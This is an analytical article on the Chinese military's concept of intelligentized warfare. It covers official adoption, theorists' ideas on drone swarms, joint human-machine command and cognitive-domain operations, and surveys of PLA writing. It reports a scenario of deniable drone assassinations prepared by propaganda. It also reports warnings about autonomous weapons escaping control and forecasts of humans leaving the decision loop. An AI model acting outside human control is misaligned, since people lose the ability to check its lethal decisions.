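# Intelligentized warfare: the Chinese military's idea of AI-driven war

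## What the term means and how it became official

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the term China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses for the kind of war it expects to follow today's, in which artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons do much of the sensing, planning and fighting. The PLA is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Much of the PLA's formal thinking about future war comes from the Academy of Military Science, its main research institute, and the National Defense University, which trains its senior commanders.

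*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes intelligentization as the third stage of China's military modernization, after mechanization and informatization. The stages follow one another but often overlap. Mechanization (机械化) means engines, armour and heavy weapons, typically pictured as a tank division. Informatization (信息化) means networks, sensors, data links and precision weapons. With these, a missile crew can hit a ship it cannot see, using the position a distant aircraft sends over a data link. Intelligentization (智能化) brings AI into the force. An early example is the drone swarm. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones in one experiment. Masaaki Yatsuzuka of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) cited such tests in a 2019 NIDS commentary as evidence that the change had already begun.

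Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, found that Chinese writers mostly use "intelligent warfare" for the use of AI in combat and "military intelligentization" for its use across the whole military, including training and logistics, though they often blur the two terms. The distinction matters for judging official documents because a government can order its forces to adopt AI without having settled how an AI-driven war would go.

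Much of AI's appeal to the PLA is speed. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually shortened to OODA and here called the decision loop. For example, a radar picks up a ship, staff officers work out whose it is and where it is heading, a commander chooses a response, and a crew fires. If one side completes these steps faster, the other is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, noted in *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化* ("Digitalization, Networkization, Intelligentization"; The Strategy Bridge, June 2017) that PLA writers repeatedly refer to Boyd's loop. AI could shorten every step of it, including the decision itself.

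### What counts as a new form of war

PLA theorists have a test for whether a technical advance has produced a new "form of war" (战争形态). Wang, Bai and Yuan (2019) set it out in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* (roughly, "Stress the main elements and do war design well"), published in the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, on 20 June 2019. They define a form of war as a historical stage of warfare identified chiefly by the technology of its main weapons. They count four so far: war with cold weapons such as swords, war with gunpowder, mechanized war and informatized war.

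Under this test, a new form of war exists only when three things have changed in turn: weapons technology, the organization of forces, and the ways of fighting. The authors call the change in weapons, which must be a change in kind, fundamental and decisive. They treat the other two changes as its consequences and as secondary markers. The tank illustrates the test, though the example is not theirs. Britain and France had tanks in the First World War, but mechanized war in this sense did not exist until armies had also built armoured divisions and learned to send them deep behind an enemy's front.

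By this standard, intelligentized war had not arrived in 2019, and the authors did not list it. They wrote that recent conflicts mixed several generations of warfare and were moving, on the whole, toward an advanced stage of informatized war with increasingly clear intelligent features. This judgement matters, they explained, because what they call war design starts with deciding which form of war lies ahead. That decision is the basis for the forecast of who might fight whom, the theory of how to win, the concept of operations and, finally, the list of forces and equipment to build. A mistake about the form of war would therefore affect what the PLA buys.

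The test's weak point is the phrase "change in kind", which the article gives no way to measure, so two officers could disagree about the same drones. The test also puts technology first by definition. This fits an older PLA maxim that Kania cites, "technology determines tactics", but leaves little room for an army that changes how it fights without new weapons.

Two other pieces on the same newspaper page show how much PLA writers could differ. Yang Yaohui described the fighting formations of each era, from the phalanx to tank groups and aircraft carrier formations. He then imagined a future force on a shared network, where a "cloud brain" would suggest moves that commanders had not thought of. Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises, was more sober, reminding readers that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war and that its organization and command were still moving from mechanization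 to informatization.

### Why the PLA wanted it

The best-known argument for taking up a third stage before the PLA had finished the second came from Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. He argued that intelligentization was a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", an image from motor racing, where the car behind has its best chance to pass at a bend. The American military lead rests on weapons, networks and habits from the informatized age. If AI changes what wins wars, some of that lead loses its value, and a latecomer with a strong technology industry can move ahead. The Strategy Bridge article also quotes Liu's warning that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

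The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that the old advantages won't carry over. AI needs data, sensors, computing power and reliable communications, which are largely products of informatization. Yang's cloud brain also requires people and weapons to be connected to the network first. A force that leads in informatization may therefore extend its lead as warfare shifts to AI. PLA writers themselves have doubts about how ready their forces are. Still, Liu's claim requires only that the contest become more open, which is much easier to believe than China leading at everything.

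Much of the PLA's evidence that warfare was about to change came from the United States. PLA analysts studied the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort of the mid-2010s to keep the American military edge through AI and human-machine teams. By January 2016, Pang Hongliang, who wrote a book on intelligentized war, was describing an "intelligentization military revolution" in PLA Daily. PLA analysts also looked closely at Deep Green, a project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had begun in the 2000s. Its software was meant to predict how a battle might develop and weigh a commander's options in real time. Yatsuzuka describes a PLA Daily commentary from December 2017 that cited a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian military robotics plan as a warning that others were moving faster. He concludes that China had been following trends set by the established military powers.

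In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and people had long thought that playing it well depended on intuition. Kania reports that the match prompted several high-level PLA workshops, and the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of one of them, on AlphaGo and the "intelligentization" of command decisions. Influential PLA strategists took the result as proof that a machine could do the kind of analysis and strategizing needed in war.

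The match was thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games. A commander has none of these advantages. The match does explain why the PLA became interested so early in command and decision-making, and not only in robots. It also influenced the vocabulary, as when Yang compared his cloud brain to AlphaGo three years later.

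Foreign wars have since strengthened the case for intelligentized warfare. In a PLA Daily commentary on the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a writer described AI-driven warfare as being at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to speed up, according to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

### From textbook to party line

The term entered official documents in steps. The Academy and the National Defense University have each published several editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook on planning and fighting wars at the highest level. The Academy's 2013 edition still described informatized war as the war to prepare for. The government's 2015 defense white paper also described war as evolving faster toward informatization.

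Xi's report to the 19th party congress in October 2017 was the first large step in making the term official. In it he used the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "speed up the development of military intelligentization", which appears in China Daily's bilingual edition, *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017). Bresnick, like Pollpeter and Kerrigan, also says that Xi called for intelligentization there. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, wrongly states that nobody mentioned it at that congress. The error may come from the official English translation, "speed up development of intelligent military", because the word "intelligentization" doesn't appear in the English text.

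The phrase is only nine characters long and appears in a list of combat readiness tasks, between the use of military force and joint operations. In the same section, Xi set a 2020 target for the earlier stages, by which time the PLA was to have basically achieved mechanization and made major progress in informatization. The term "intelligentized warfare" does not appear in the military section, and Xi endorsed a programme without specifying what kind of war it was for. According to Yatsuzuka, Chinese debate on the subject suddenly picked up after the speech.

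Intelligentized warfare itself entered official language on 24 July 2019, when the State Council Information Office published a defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The official English version says war is "evolving in form" toward informatized warfare and "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) gives a closer translation, in which the evolution toward informatized warfare is accelerating and "intelligentized warfare" is on the horizon. Both versions place the PLA in the second stage and the new form of war in the future, as Wang, Bai and Yuan had done a month before. The white paper lists the technologies behind the shift as AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things.

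In August 2020 the PLA's National Defense University revised its own edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*. In *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief, Joel Wuthnow of the U.S. National Defense University compared it with the 2017 text. The postscript lists the shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the revision. Most chapters on the individual services now include intelligentization as a requirement; the navy chapter, for instance, calls for "intelligentized equipment". But the new section on the character of war is about "informationized local wars", whose intelligentized features "are becoming steadily more apparent".

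The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, made the language a planning instruction. The military was to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". The word "integrated" fits poorly with Liu's racing metaphor, because it commits the PLA to work on all three stages at once rather than skip ahead. Xi repeated the formula at the 20th party congress in October 2022, where Takagi counts three uses of "intelligentization". The Hudson Institute dates the concept's entry into national defense policy to the congress, but the five-year plan had already made it policy.

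Xi's most recent statement goes a little further, making the goal a whole system rather than just faster development. On 30 July 2026 he led a study session on military modernization for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. According to *Xi Focus* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". In Xinhua's Chinese account the last phrase is 智能化军事体系, and the remarks concern the 15th Five-Year Plan period, 2026 to 2030. The word "gradually" suggests that the system does not yet exist.

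### How official is it?

Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 textbook marks a decisive turn in doctrine and makes intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm" of future conflict. This is hard to reconcile with Bresnick's account, in which the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, or on exactly how AI fits into them, and keeps its definitions "purposefully vague".

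Bresnick's reading is closer to the evidence. Mayer quotes no passage in which the textbook gives intelligentized war that rank, and the passages Wuthnow quotes instead describe informatized war with new features. Wuthnow also says the 2020 edition does not fundamentally rethink strategy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force translation series, introduces the textbook as a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. Wuthnow more carefully describes it as teaching material for senior officers and not doctrine as such, although the people who wrote it probably had access to classified strategy. It is therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants its future generals to know, but it does not show that the Central Military Commission has approved a way of fighting.

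Mayer's view has some support. The postscript treats the shift toward intelligentization as a major trend, and Xi has called for military intelligentization at two consecutive party congresses. Intelligentization is as official as anything in Chinese defence policy as a programme for building the force. The theory of how that force would fight is much less settled, at least in public. Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles from party, government and military outlets, published between October 2017 and December 2020, and found enough disagreement to suggest that the PLA had no official understanding of what intelligent warfare basically is. Yatsuzuka, writing soon after the white paper, saw some consensus that the PLA should prepare for such a war, but could not tell how Chinese officers thought it would differ from informatized war.

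Some of that uncertainty may go back well before the white paper. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who had run informatization for the PLA's General Staff, described digitalization, networkization and intelligentization as three steps within a single "information revolution". In his account, intelligentization completes the second stage rather than starting a third.

Any answer is tentative because the PLA's actual strategy is in its military strategic guidelines, which the Central Military Commission revises from time to time and has not made public in recent years. Both Wuthnow and Yatsuzuka infer from official phrasing that the Commission adopted a new set, "for the new era", sometime after the 2017 congress. Yatsuzuka thinks it was written with intelligent warfare in mind, and he may be right. The PLA could also have a classified definition that is much more precise than anything in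 print, and Bresnick's finding covers only what the PLA has released. Outsiders have to rely on commentaries, reports and journal articles by individual Chinese strategists and scholars, which Bresnick puts in the thousands.

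## How Chinese theorists expect such a war to be fought

Pang Hongliang, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University, published the book *Intelligentized Warfare* in 2004, thirteen years before Xi called for intelligentization at a party congress. He returned to the subject in his January 2016 article in PLA Daily and in a second book in 2018, which later appeared in Japanese with a subtitle about a new, "people-friendly" kind of war. According to notes on that edition published by a Japanese reader, Nishio, the book's main claim is that armies will compete over algorithms instead of the strength and performance of their weapons.

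Pang's claim is more informative than the formal definitions because it could turn out to be false. Iida's survey of PLA writing, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), gives one definition by Li Minghai of the same university. Li calls intelligentized warfare an integrated kind of war, based on the Internet of Things, in which forces use intelligentized weapons and matching methods on land, at sea, in the air, in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. This is nearly circular, since it explains intelligentized war by intelligentized weapons.

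In Pang's account, soldiers in older armies each processed information for themselves. Long-distance communications then let a headquarters direct a whole force as one body, and better sensors sent the headquarters more data than it could use. Because the links have limited capacity and staff can read only some of what arrives, software takes over part of the work. The software then determines how many drones one person can control and how much data a commander can use. Pang concludes that most of the difference between two sides' weapons will lie in their algorithms.

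The argument does not fully support that conclusion. Better software makes each missile more effective, but it doesn't help an army that has run out of interceptors. The claim is most plausible for a war between two industrial powers with similar hardware.

### The political cost of an unmanned war

Pang also expects unmanned war to spare governments the loss of soldiers, since none die or become prisoners if machines do the fighting. He argues that the idea of war without casualties spread from the 1999 Kosovo war, in which the United States lost nobody in combat. Conquest and occupation would bring casualties back, so Pang asks whether a state needs to conquer or occupy at all when it could break the enemy's will directly. His example is the killing of Osama bin Laden.

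One of his scenarios is remote assassination, in which drones kill policymakers or commanders and leave no evidence of who sent them. Such a killing could enrage the target country and harden its policies, so the attacker first runs a public opinion campaign to make the leader despised at home.

Such a war would not necessarily be "people-friendly". Nishio objects that it spares only the people of the technically advanced side, while the other side's people still die. The losses a war would bring also help deter governments from starting one, and Pang himself says that the prospect of mass death from nuclear retaliation has deterred war. If unmanned weapons halved the deaths in each war but governments started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half.

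PLA writers have warned that fewer casualties could lower the threshold for going to war. Iida cites examples from PLA Daily in 2018 and 2019. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng repeated the warning in the same newspaper on 12 November 2026, this time about highly autonomous attack weapons.

A war that starts with drones may not keep casualties low. A government whose drones lose has to accept defeat or send people, and an enemy without good drones can attack cities instead. Nuclear powers would still fear that a war between them could turn nuclear. Drones would probably first make governments more willing to launch deniable attacks and to strike countries that can't hit back.

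### Four mechanisms

The argument for joint human-machine decisions starts from the need to complete the decision loop before the enemy does. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to keep up. Dong Jianmin, one of the writers in Iida's survey, made a similar argument.

In a joint decision, sensors feed data into a shared picture of the battlefield. Software sorts the data, estimates what the enemy might do, and proposes several responses. The commander chooses one, and its results are used to update the picture. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors call such a system a "command brain". They see today's command software as a tool outside the commander's brain and expect the new kind to work as an extension of that brain.

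The clearest division of labour between people and machines in Iida's survey is a 2019 proposal by Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science. Machines would command fast tactical work such as air, missile and network defence and take over part of campaign planning, while people would still make strategic decisions. People may not have time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile, but a government can usually take an hour to decide whether to start a war. Tactical and strategic decisions are hard to separate, though, because a machine that shoots down the wrong aircraft can cause a strategic crisis in seconds. The proposal allows for this by keeping people in direct command of politically sensitive tactical actions.

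Mixed manned and unmanned forces follow from the same division. Li Fenglei, of the state-owned missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, expects people to move to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns while machines fight at the front. A 2019 commentary in *China National Defense Daily* applied this to war at sea. Navies now find enemy ships largely with crewed patrol and early warning aircraft, and losing one would leave the commander knowing much less about the battle. In a mixed force, drones would fly ahead to find and track the ships. Other drones would jam enemy radar or act as decoys, and drones high above would relay communications and help guide long-range missiles. The radio link is the weak point, because if the enemy jams it, the drones must operate without human direction or stop being useful.

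Swarms avoid some of that dependence because no central controller has to steer each drone. In 1987 the American programmer Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock convincingly if each one follows three rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their heading and stay near the group. A military swarm might add two more, such as "if a neighbour has chosen a target, choose another" and "if a neighbour disappears, fill the gap". The group then spreads across its targets and closes up after losses, even though no drone has a plan of the whole attack.

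Sheng, Liang and Song want to extend this principle to the whole force. Commanders would do more of their work before the battle, setting the rules of engagement, the limits of each unit's authority and how units should cooperate. Large numbers of "micro decision centres" would then act on those rules, and coordinated behaviour would emerge from their individual actions.

The PLA writers in Iida's survey also like swarms for their low price. The drones cost less than air-to-ground missiles, the attack can continue after some of them are lost, and the defender may have to use expensive weapons against cheap drones. But if all the drones follow the same rules, an enemy who learns to fool one may be able to fool the rest. Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao, writing in PLA Daily in August 2026, add that the more autonomous a system is, the harder its behaviour is to predict.

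Chinese theorists describe two quite different kinds of operations against the cognitive domain. Li Yi, writing in People's Daily in 2020, described using cultural communication and public opinion to weaken the enemy's judgement and will to resist while protecting one's own. Dong's more technical version involves analysing enemy decisions in real time and using computer code to control the enemy's command centre, ultimately to control what the enemy thinks.

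No known technology lets an army control a commander's thoughts through his computer. Feeding him false data and flooding his country with propaganda are both much more realistic, though propaganda is slow and its effects are hard to measure. Pang's assassination scenario uses propaganda in a more limited way, to prepare the public for a drone strike.

### Finding and striking the key nodes

These mechanisms serve an older PLA idea that Western analysts call system destruction. In this view, the enemy's forces are a system of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supply, held together by communications. An attacker can paralyse the whole system without destroying most of it by striking its key nodes, such as a command post or a data relay. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which the PLA would use big data and AI to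 find those nodes quickly and strike them with forces from several services.

In PLA Daily on 28 July 2026, He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong described how software might find a command post. Because camouflage and decoys can hide what a headquarters looks like, the software would look for how it behaves: its rhythm of decisions, its pattern of messages in and out, and its typical level of radio power. It would compare these clues with infrared and terrain data and combine the probabilities. A post that had stayed silent for hours would go onto the tracking list once it transmitted.

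Software then assigns weapons, plots routes and works out how to get past the defences at the same time, without passing the plan through a series of human approvals. It keeps adjusting the attack if the target moves, and a swarm can arrive from several directions. The three theorists also redefine success as disabling the post's ability to pass on information and issue orders, so a small, well-aimed weapon might achieve as much as a heavy one and set off failures elsewhere in the system.

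System destruction assumes the enemy has a few nodes it can't do without. Yet PLA theorists want their own forces to have no such nodes. In PLA Daily on 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng described a network of soldiers, drones and headquarters that could keep a basic decision loop going after losing a command post. If the PLA can build such a network, so can the United States, and system destruction would then be much less effective against American forces.

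A hypothetical example shows how AI could speed up a search. A PLA staff is looking for an enemy command ship among 300 ship contacts. One person checking each contact for two minutes would need ten hours, and the ship, moving at 20 knots, would travel 200 nautical miles in that time. If software correctly dismisses 285 contacts as merchant ships and fishing boats, the person can check the remaining 15 in 30 minutes, during which the ship would travel only ten nautical miles.

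Suppose the command ship then switches off its radar and broadcasts the identity of a container ship. The sensor reports the false identity, the software puts the ship among the 285 contacts it dismisses, and nobody looks at it. The staff still finishes in half an hour, but with the wrong answer and no sign of the error. Someone checking by hand might also have missed the ship but would at least have looked at it. Checking 30 of the dismissed contacts at random would add an hour and have only about a one-in-ten chance of including the ship. The enemy could also send out 60 decoys that look like warships, which would leave the staff with 75 contacts to check and take two and a half hours.

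Comparing data from several kinds of sensor, as He, Xu and Liu propose, would help unless the enemy had fooled every sensor. Zhang and Meng describe filtering as subtraction, in which software removes the noise and passes on only what a commander needs. In the example, the software removes the command ship too. A PLA Daily article carried on 5 November 2026 argues more generally that AI has embedded uncertainty in every link of the command chain, where it is better hidden, rather than eliminating it.

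### Two disputes about what is new

Takagi thinks the core of intelligentized warfare is control of the enemy leaders' will, while other analysts emphasize speed and autonomy. Pang's goal of breaking the enemy's will without conquering territory is good support for Takagi's reading. Iida also found strong interest in the cognitive domain and thinks it deserves watching, given the old Chinese ideal of winning without fighting.

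Takagi's reading fits Pang and Li Yi well, but as an account of intelligentized warfare as a whole, it gives too much weight to one of the four mechanisms. Most of the machinery the Chinese theorists describe would be useful even if it never changed anyone's mind. A swarm, for example, can overwhelm a ship's defences without influencing its captain. The PLA Daily articles of 2026 also deal much more with software, networks and command than with persuasion. When Zhang and Meng write about a revolution in "cognition", they mean how the PLA's own commanders should understand a battle.

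Chinese writers also disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new form of war. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI only improves informatized war and leaves nuclear stability intact. Some military writers come close to the first claim. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's Army Infantry College, for example, called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare, though they also thought it went beyond informatized warfare.

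Iida suggests that the disagreement partly reflects different forecasts. Writers who expect AI to remain an assistant see continuity, while those who expect it to soon match or replace human intelligence see a break. By that reasoning, the case for continuity has weakened since 2020. Sheng, Liang and Song now describe AI as approaching or passing human level in image recognition, route planning and drafting plans. But under the PLA's own test, a new form of war also requires changes in organization and ways of fighting, and on that point Jia and Wang may be right for some time yet.

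Their claim about nuclear weapons is harder to judge. Nuclear stability depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI found 95 of a country's 100 mobile launchers, the other five could still destroy cities, and few leaders would take that risk. This supports Jia and Wang. But a government that believes its launchers are becoming easier to find may put them on higher alert. An attack on command posts in a conventional war could also look like the start of a nuclear one, especially if the same posts control both kinds of weapon. Sheng, Liang and Song disagree with Jia and Wang here, listing damage to strategic stability among the dangers of autonomous attack weapons.

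### What changed in the articles of late 2026

Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei wrote in PLA Daily on 3 November 2026 that the speed of weapons and command systems is approaching physical limits, and that further gains bring less and less benefit. They argue that mechanized armies competed mainly over how fast they could move and strike, and informatized armies over how fast their whole system ran. They expect intelligentized armies to compete over how fast that system improves during the war.

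Chinese theorists describe three ways for forces to improve. A single aircraft or vehicle can learn from its own fights, even when communications are poor. A digital copy of the battlefield can test new software before the force installs it. Units can also share what they learn through a combat cloud. For example, a fighter that encounters a new kind of jamming can send the countermeasure within minutes to aircraft fighting elsewhere, so a secret weapon would surprise the enemy only briefly.

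Slowing the enemy's updates therefore becomes a mission of its own, which requires learning when and how the enemy's aircraft and ships receive new software. A long war also favours the side that learns faster, and the authors think a quick victory between near equals would be very difficult. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of paralysing an enemy by hitting a few nodes at the start. Learning during a war is also risky, because an enemy who knows that the system learns from his behaviour can deliberately mislead it and so spread a false lesson through the whole force.

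Kong, Chen and Sun add a new unit of analysis, the "military agent" (军事智能体), which they treat as a new kind of combat entity. It combines intelligent hardware, autonomous algorithms and the rules by which these interact. The three expect agents to replace the step-by-step decision loop with something closer to continuous response. They also warn that soldiers who depend on agents may lose their skills, so an army's fighting power could fall sharply when the systems fail.

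Wu Mingxi, a Chinese weapons scientist who published a book on intelligentized warfare in 2020, had already described a progression from machines that assist people to machines that act under rules people have written. Sheng, Liang and Song describe a similar progression in three stages. The PLA first adds AI to its existing structure, then rebuilds the structure around AI, and finally has a force that adapts by itself. People approve each step at first, later supervise and step in when needed, and may end up outside the loop. Sheng, Liang and Song present this last step only as a possibility, and they want more human constraint as autonomy grows. They also explain what can go wrong more fully than most. Poisoned data or a misled sensor can make one node fail, and automatic decisions can spread that failure through the network until the system collapses.

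Zhang and Meng think the best plan changes too quickly to be worth seeking, whereas earlier writers in Iida's survey, such as Li Minghai, expected people and machines to find the best solution together. Zhang and Meng would have software list the options with their odds and drawbacks, and have the commander choose one that is good enough and easy to adapt. Yang Lan, in an October article on joint planning, similarly has people set the direction, machines simulate the options and people decide.

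Other writers worried more about the PLA's habits than about its algorithms. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone, according to a PLA Daily article published on 1 October. Zhang Xicheng complained on 25 November that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old experience. He wrote that smart devices that share no data are just "technological ornaments". He also reversed Liu Guozhi's racing metaphor, warning that an army that falls even slightly behind in the new fields is unlikely to get another chance to overtake on the curve.

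## What surveys of Chinese military writing find

A single article in PLA Daily is weak evidence about the PLA, because another officer may have argued the opposite a week earlier. Four studies avoid this problem by covering many articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan wrote the earliest for CNA, an American research organization. Bresnick read academic journals, and Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read a year of military theory in PLA Daily. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched eight and a half years of PLA Daily for keywords.

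| Study | Texts | Period | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from party, government and military outlets | October 2017 to December 2020 | Reading |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of which discuss barriers | 2020 to 2022 | Reading, with a log of the concerns in each of the 59 |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily theory articles, 132 of them on military AI | 2023 | Reading, with counts by use |
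| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, about 57,000 of them on AI, command or party control | January 2018 to June 2026 | Keyword search of the full text |

Takagi's articles come from the newspaper and period that Lim searched, so agreement between those two studies rests partly on the same texts.

Bresnick's sample is the most technical. He searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers, for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence". People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59 papers on barriers, arms industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that the PLA needed to improve in that area. This is a reasonable way to read cautious authors, but it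 will sometimes lead him to read an engineer's enthusiasm for 5G as criticism of the PLA's radios.

### What Chinese authors think is holding the PLA back

Many of the problems start with data. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in more than four decades, and several writers in Bresnick's sample doubted that exercises were large or intense enough to make up for this.

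Much machine learning also needs labelled examples, such as thousands of radar images marked "destroyer" or "tanker". Articles in Takagi's sample point out that reconnaissance data and intercepted messages arrive without labels, and that an enemy's camouflage and deception mix false data with true. A war would therefore give the PLA data it lacks, but that data would be much harder to trust. In peacetime a navy can check a label by sending an aircraft to look at the ship, but in wartime the aircraft may be shot down and the "destroyer" may be a decoy.

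The proposed remedies include learning methods that need few examples, partnerships with commercial data firms, and simulation. Simulation is the least convincing of these for combat because its designers must already know roughly how the enemy will fight.

The bluntest complaint about sensors in Bresnick's sample comes from the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance, who wrote that China makes many kinds of sensors but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. He also wanted the state to fund sensor companies, so he had a reason to overstate the problem. Other authors complained more narrowly about underwater sensors and the difficulty of telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters.

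Communications are a problem even when the sensors work. Links can be jammed, and drones produce more video than many military links can carry. A swarm needs more from its network than a single remote-controlled drone does, because its members must constantly share data. Long-range data links are close to impossible underwater. Some authors conclude that drones should act more independently, but a drone that can't contact its operators needs especially thorough testing.

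Testing is weak too. Several authors thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Just ten kinds each of weather, terrain, jamming and enemy behaviour make 10,000 combinations, without counting tests of how the weapon works alongside others. The PLA also lacks common standards for data, algorithms and unmanned vehicles, so a drone that passes its own tests may still fail as part of a larger force.

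For these reasons, the writers doubt that soldiers can trust the systems. They worry that nobody can explain why a neural network made a recommendation, and that an enemy can craft inputs that make it misread an image. They also say AI can't reason about abstract ideas, which was a fair criticism in 2020 but is now badly out of date. Better models help less with the other problems, since they can't make up for a bad sonar or send video over a jammed link.

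Most of the experts in Bresnick's sample believed the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an overstatement. He also notes that the US military seems to have many of the same problems, so the list of barriers doesn't show which country is ahead.

### Why PLA writers want to press on

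Of the 132 articles on military AI in Takagi's sample, 40 discussed decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive domain operations, and 10 situational awareness (knowing where both sides' forces are and what they are doing). Others covered training, logistics and weapons development. Almost three times as many articles discussed decision-making as cognitive domain operations, which is another reason to doubt Takagi's reading of intelligentized warfare as mainly a contest over the enemy's will.

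Takagi studied whether the PLA was overlooking AI's weaknesses and found that it was not. Chinese military writers warned about biased training data, weapons that escape control and the limits of chatbots on military subjects missing from their training data. They still want to pursue AI because they expect it to create a new form of war in which many of today's problems may no longer matter. They compare this to early twentieth-century London, where manure from 300,000 horses seemed an unsolvable problem until cars replaced the horses.

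The comparison does not work for data. Cars got rid of the manure by replacing horses, but AI-driven war would need more data than war does today, and the enemy would have more reason to corrupt it.

Another argument in the sample, based on ChatGPT, is that a large enough model with enough data can develop abilities that smaller models lack. That has held up much better, because models have improved greatly since 2023. Some writers also hope that AI can learn war without human experience, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. This would avoid the shortage of combat data, but war differs from Go in the same ways that weaken the AlphaGo comparison.

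PLA writers often repeat the maxim that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Takagi compares their ambition with two theories from between the world wars. Giulio Douhet's theory that bombing alone could break an enemy's will failed, while the German theory of armoured warfare helped defeat a French army that had more and better tanks. German officers developed their theory in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, so the PLA's early start is not foolish in itself. But the Germans could test their ideas with real vehicles in the field, and the writers in Bresnick's sample complain that the PLA lacks good ways to test AI.

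### Does China want machines to replace commanders?

A report by the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), quoted in Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger*, says that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA. It concludes that they want, as far as possible, "to remove the individual soldier from the decision-making process" in favour of machine-driven guidance. *How China Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Sullivan, 2025) says that TRADOC's account of the PLA would inform US Army courses, doctrine and the mock enemy at its training centres.

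Most Chinese military writers expect that war will still need people. Many of those whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan read seemed to draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. They argued that people must still design and manage the weapons, that war is about influencing a human enemy, and that machines can't match human creativity. A minority expected machines to replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex.

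Lim counted articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides". The total rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. The usual justification for human command is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim also found that articles defended human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control.

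The rise is smaller as a share of AI articles, with those reserving authority for humans going from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Many AI articles have nothing to do with command, though, so a better comparison is with articles on both AI and command, which roughly tripled. Relative to these, articles reserving authority for humans became only slightly more common. PLA Daily has kept repeating that humans will hold authority as interest in AI has grown, but the figures don't show that the PLA has become much more insistent about it.

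Keyword counts can also mislead. Lim counts the phrase "human-in-the-loop", for example, which appears both in articles that defend human control and in articles that treat it as a temporary stage. He cautions that his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and do not replace close reading of each article.

Some articles in Takagi's sample treat human control as temporary and forecast three phases. In the first, AI helps a commander think, for example by finding similar cases in the history of war. In the second, it drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, it takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. Supporters of this forecast cite AI's high scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad as a sign that it could surpass most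 commanders. Other articles in the sample insist that humans will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi doesn't say how many articles take each side.

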